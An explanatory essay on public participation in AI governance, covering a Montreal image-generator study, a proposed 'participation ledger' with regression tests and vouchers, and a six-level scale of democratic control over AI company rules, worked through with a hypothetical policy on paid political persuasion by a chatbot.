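A company could find out whether it had understood what people wanted by checking the final result with the public. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, describes a two-year project with 30 community organisations in Montreal that adjusted an image generator to produce images of more inclusive public spaces. Residents then made 2,100 judgments comparing the adjusted model with the original. They preferred the adjusted model in 700, preferred the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100.

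The adjusted model therefore won 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference, but only a third of all judgments. A company that published only the first figure would exaggerate its success. Checking is useful only if the company also reports the neutral and negative answers. The exercise tested whether residents liked the images, so it doesn't show whether checking makes people more willing to accept a result.

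The strongest safeguard is to make some results binding, because the company then can't ignore them. It is unclear how many people want this. *Perception of the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies in deeply divided places* reports that the public in Northern Ireland supported letting a citizens' assembly make decisions, even when they disagreed with the result, although support was lower among people with strong ideological views. Elected politicians opposed this and preferred an assembly that only made recommendations. By contrast, Goovaerts and colleagues cite research finding limited public support for giving mini-publics binding power. Northern Ireland's frequent political deadlock may explain some of the difference. An AI company's executives are in much the same position as the politicians and would probably also prefer recommendations to binding decisions.

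### How would a participation ledger work?

Companies often say that public input "informed" their rules, a claim that is hard to disprove. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a computer-readable record that links each contribution to whatever it changed.

In the paper's example, people at a workshop notice that an image generator leaves continuous wheelchair-accessible paths out of its pictures of a waterfront. A facilitator records the complaint, what the participants were paid, and how others may reuse their contribution. The developers record the change they made in response and attach a test, which the model passes. The test consists of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that participants wrote.

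When a later version fails the same test, the facilitator can issue a "capability voucher", which pauses image generation until the developers fix the problem. The people who contributed the test receive "participation credits", which an organisation can turn into payment. Repeating the test is probably the most valuable part of the design, because a company could otherwise adopt and announce a change, then lose it in the next version without anyone noticing.

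Mushkani looked for this kind of information in the public documents of four urban AI projects. Only one project specified how it paid participants, and none gave enough detail to trace which contributions led to which changes. These projects had tried to involve people, so the gaps may reflect poor record-keeping more than an attempt to hide anything.

The ledger would not stop a determined company from misleading people. It records what developers say motivated a change, and they could credit the public for something they had already planned. Digital fingerprints would reveal later edits to the record, but not a comment that nobody entered. The basic design links contributions to the changes they led to, so a company would have to separately record why it rejected the others. Mushkani warns that organisations might focus on filling in the form, that people might submit poor tests to earn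 credits, and that an employer or government could use the records to identify dissenters. The proposal has been checked only with sample entries, not in a working public service.

### How much power should a company hand over?

Ovadya and colleagues distinguish six levels of democratic control, which they illustrate with rules on persuasion by AI. On the same subject, suppose a company is deciding whether political campaigns may pay for its chatbot to argue their case, and asks 200 randomly chosen users to spend three weekends on the question.

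| Level | What happens to the rule on paid political persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes it alone |
| 1 | The users make recommendations, and the company does what it likes with them |
| 2 | The users write the rule, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| 3 | The users' rule takes effect, and the company can't veto it if it is feasible and within the agreed subject |
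| 4 | The company also commits to starting a new binding process whenever a set condition is met, such as the release of a major model |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes take place |

On this scale, Anthropic's public constitution project moved from Level 0 to Level 1. Ovadya and colleagues say it could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the public's principles and choose which to accept. Meta's forums on AI are also at Level 1. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 for its rulings on individual posts but only Level 1 for its advice on policy. The board was not designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a process democratic in every respect.

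The scale makes exaggeration easier to spot. At Level 1, the company could drop the users' main recommendation, keep a minor one, and announce that the public had shaped its policy. Suppose it instead commits to Level 2 and promises to veto only rules that are illegal, technically impossible or dangerous. The users decide that the chatbot may argue for a campaign only if every such reply names who is paying. The company expects this rule to put off advertisers, but lost revenue is not a ground for a veto, so it must adopt the rule or publicly break its promise.

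The company would then enter the recommendation in the ledger, link it to the new rule, and attach a test of 50 sample conversations. Suppose the first model names the sponsor in 49 of them, but an updated version six months later names it in only 38. A consumer organisation with the authority to issue vouchers could then suspend paid campaigning until the company fixed the model. The suspension would work only if the company had agreed to it beforehand and built a way to switch the feature off.

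The arrangement can produce a rule too late, as when the process takes four months and an election is three months away. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes needn't be slow if people invest in better ones, and that good rules might even speed up innovation, but this is more a hope than a finding. A company could forbid paid campaigning until users have decided, so that any loss from the delay falls on the company.

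Political parties would also have a strong reason to influence the 200 users. The company could also choose a friendly consumer organisation to hold the vouchers. Kim and colleagues reviewed 37 AI projects and found that researchers usually started the recruitment themselves and often left out details of it. An independent body could select both the users and the organisation and publish its method, but it would need funding that the company couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome result.

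A binding decision can also be a bad one. For example, the users might not realise that people will copy the chatbot's arguments into messages and leave out the sponsor's name. Ovadya and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a process has well-informed, representative participants and can withstand manipulation, before giving it more power. They also suggest that a decision could bind the company for a limited period, such as two years. An exception for emergencies would let the company correct a dangerous mistake sooner, but the company could also use it to escape an inconvenient rule, so somebody outside the company should decide what counts as an emergency.

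They think the moral case for handing over power is stronger when a decision affects third parties, when people can't easily avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to make the handover worthwhile. Paid political persuasion could meet all three conditions, because a voter who never uses the chatbot still has to live with the election result. The chatbot's tone usually meets none of them, so an honest survey and a setting users can change would be enough.
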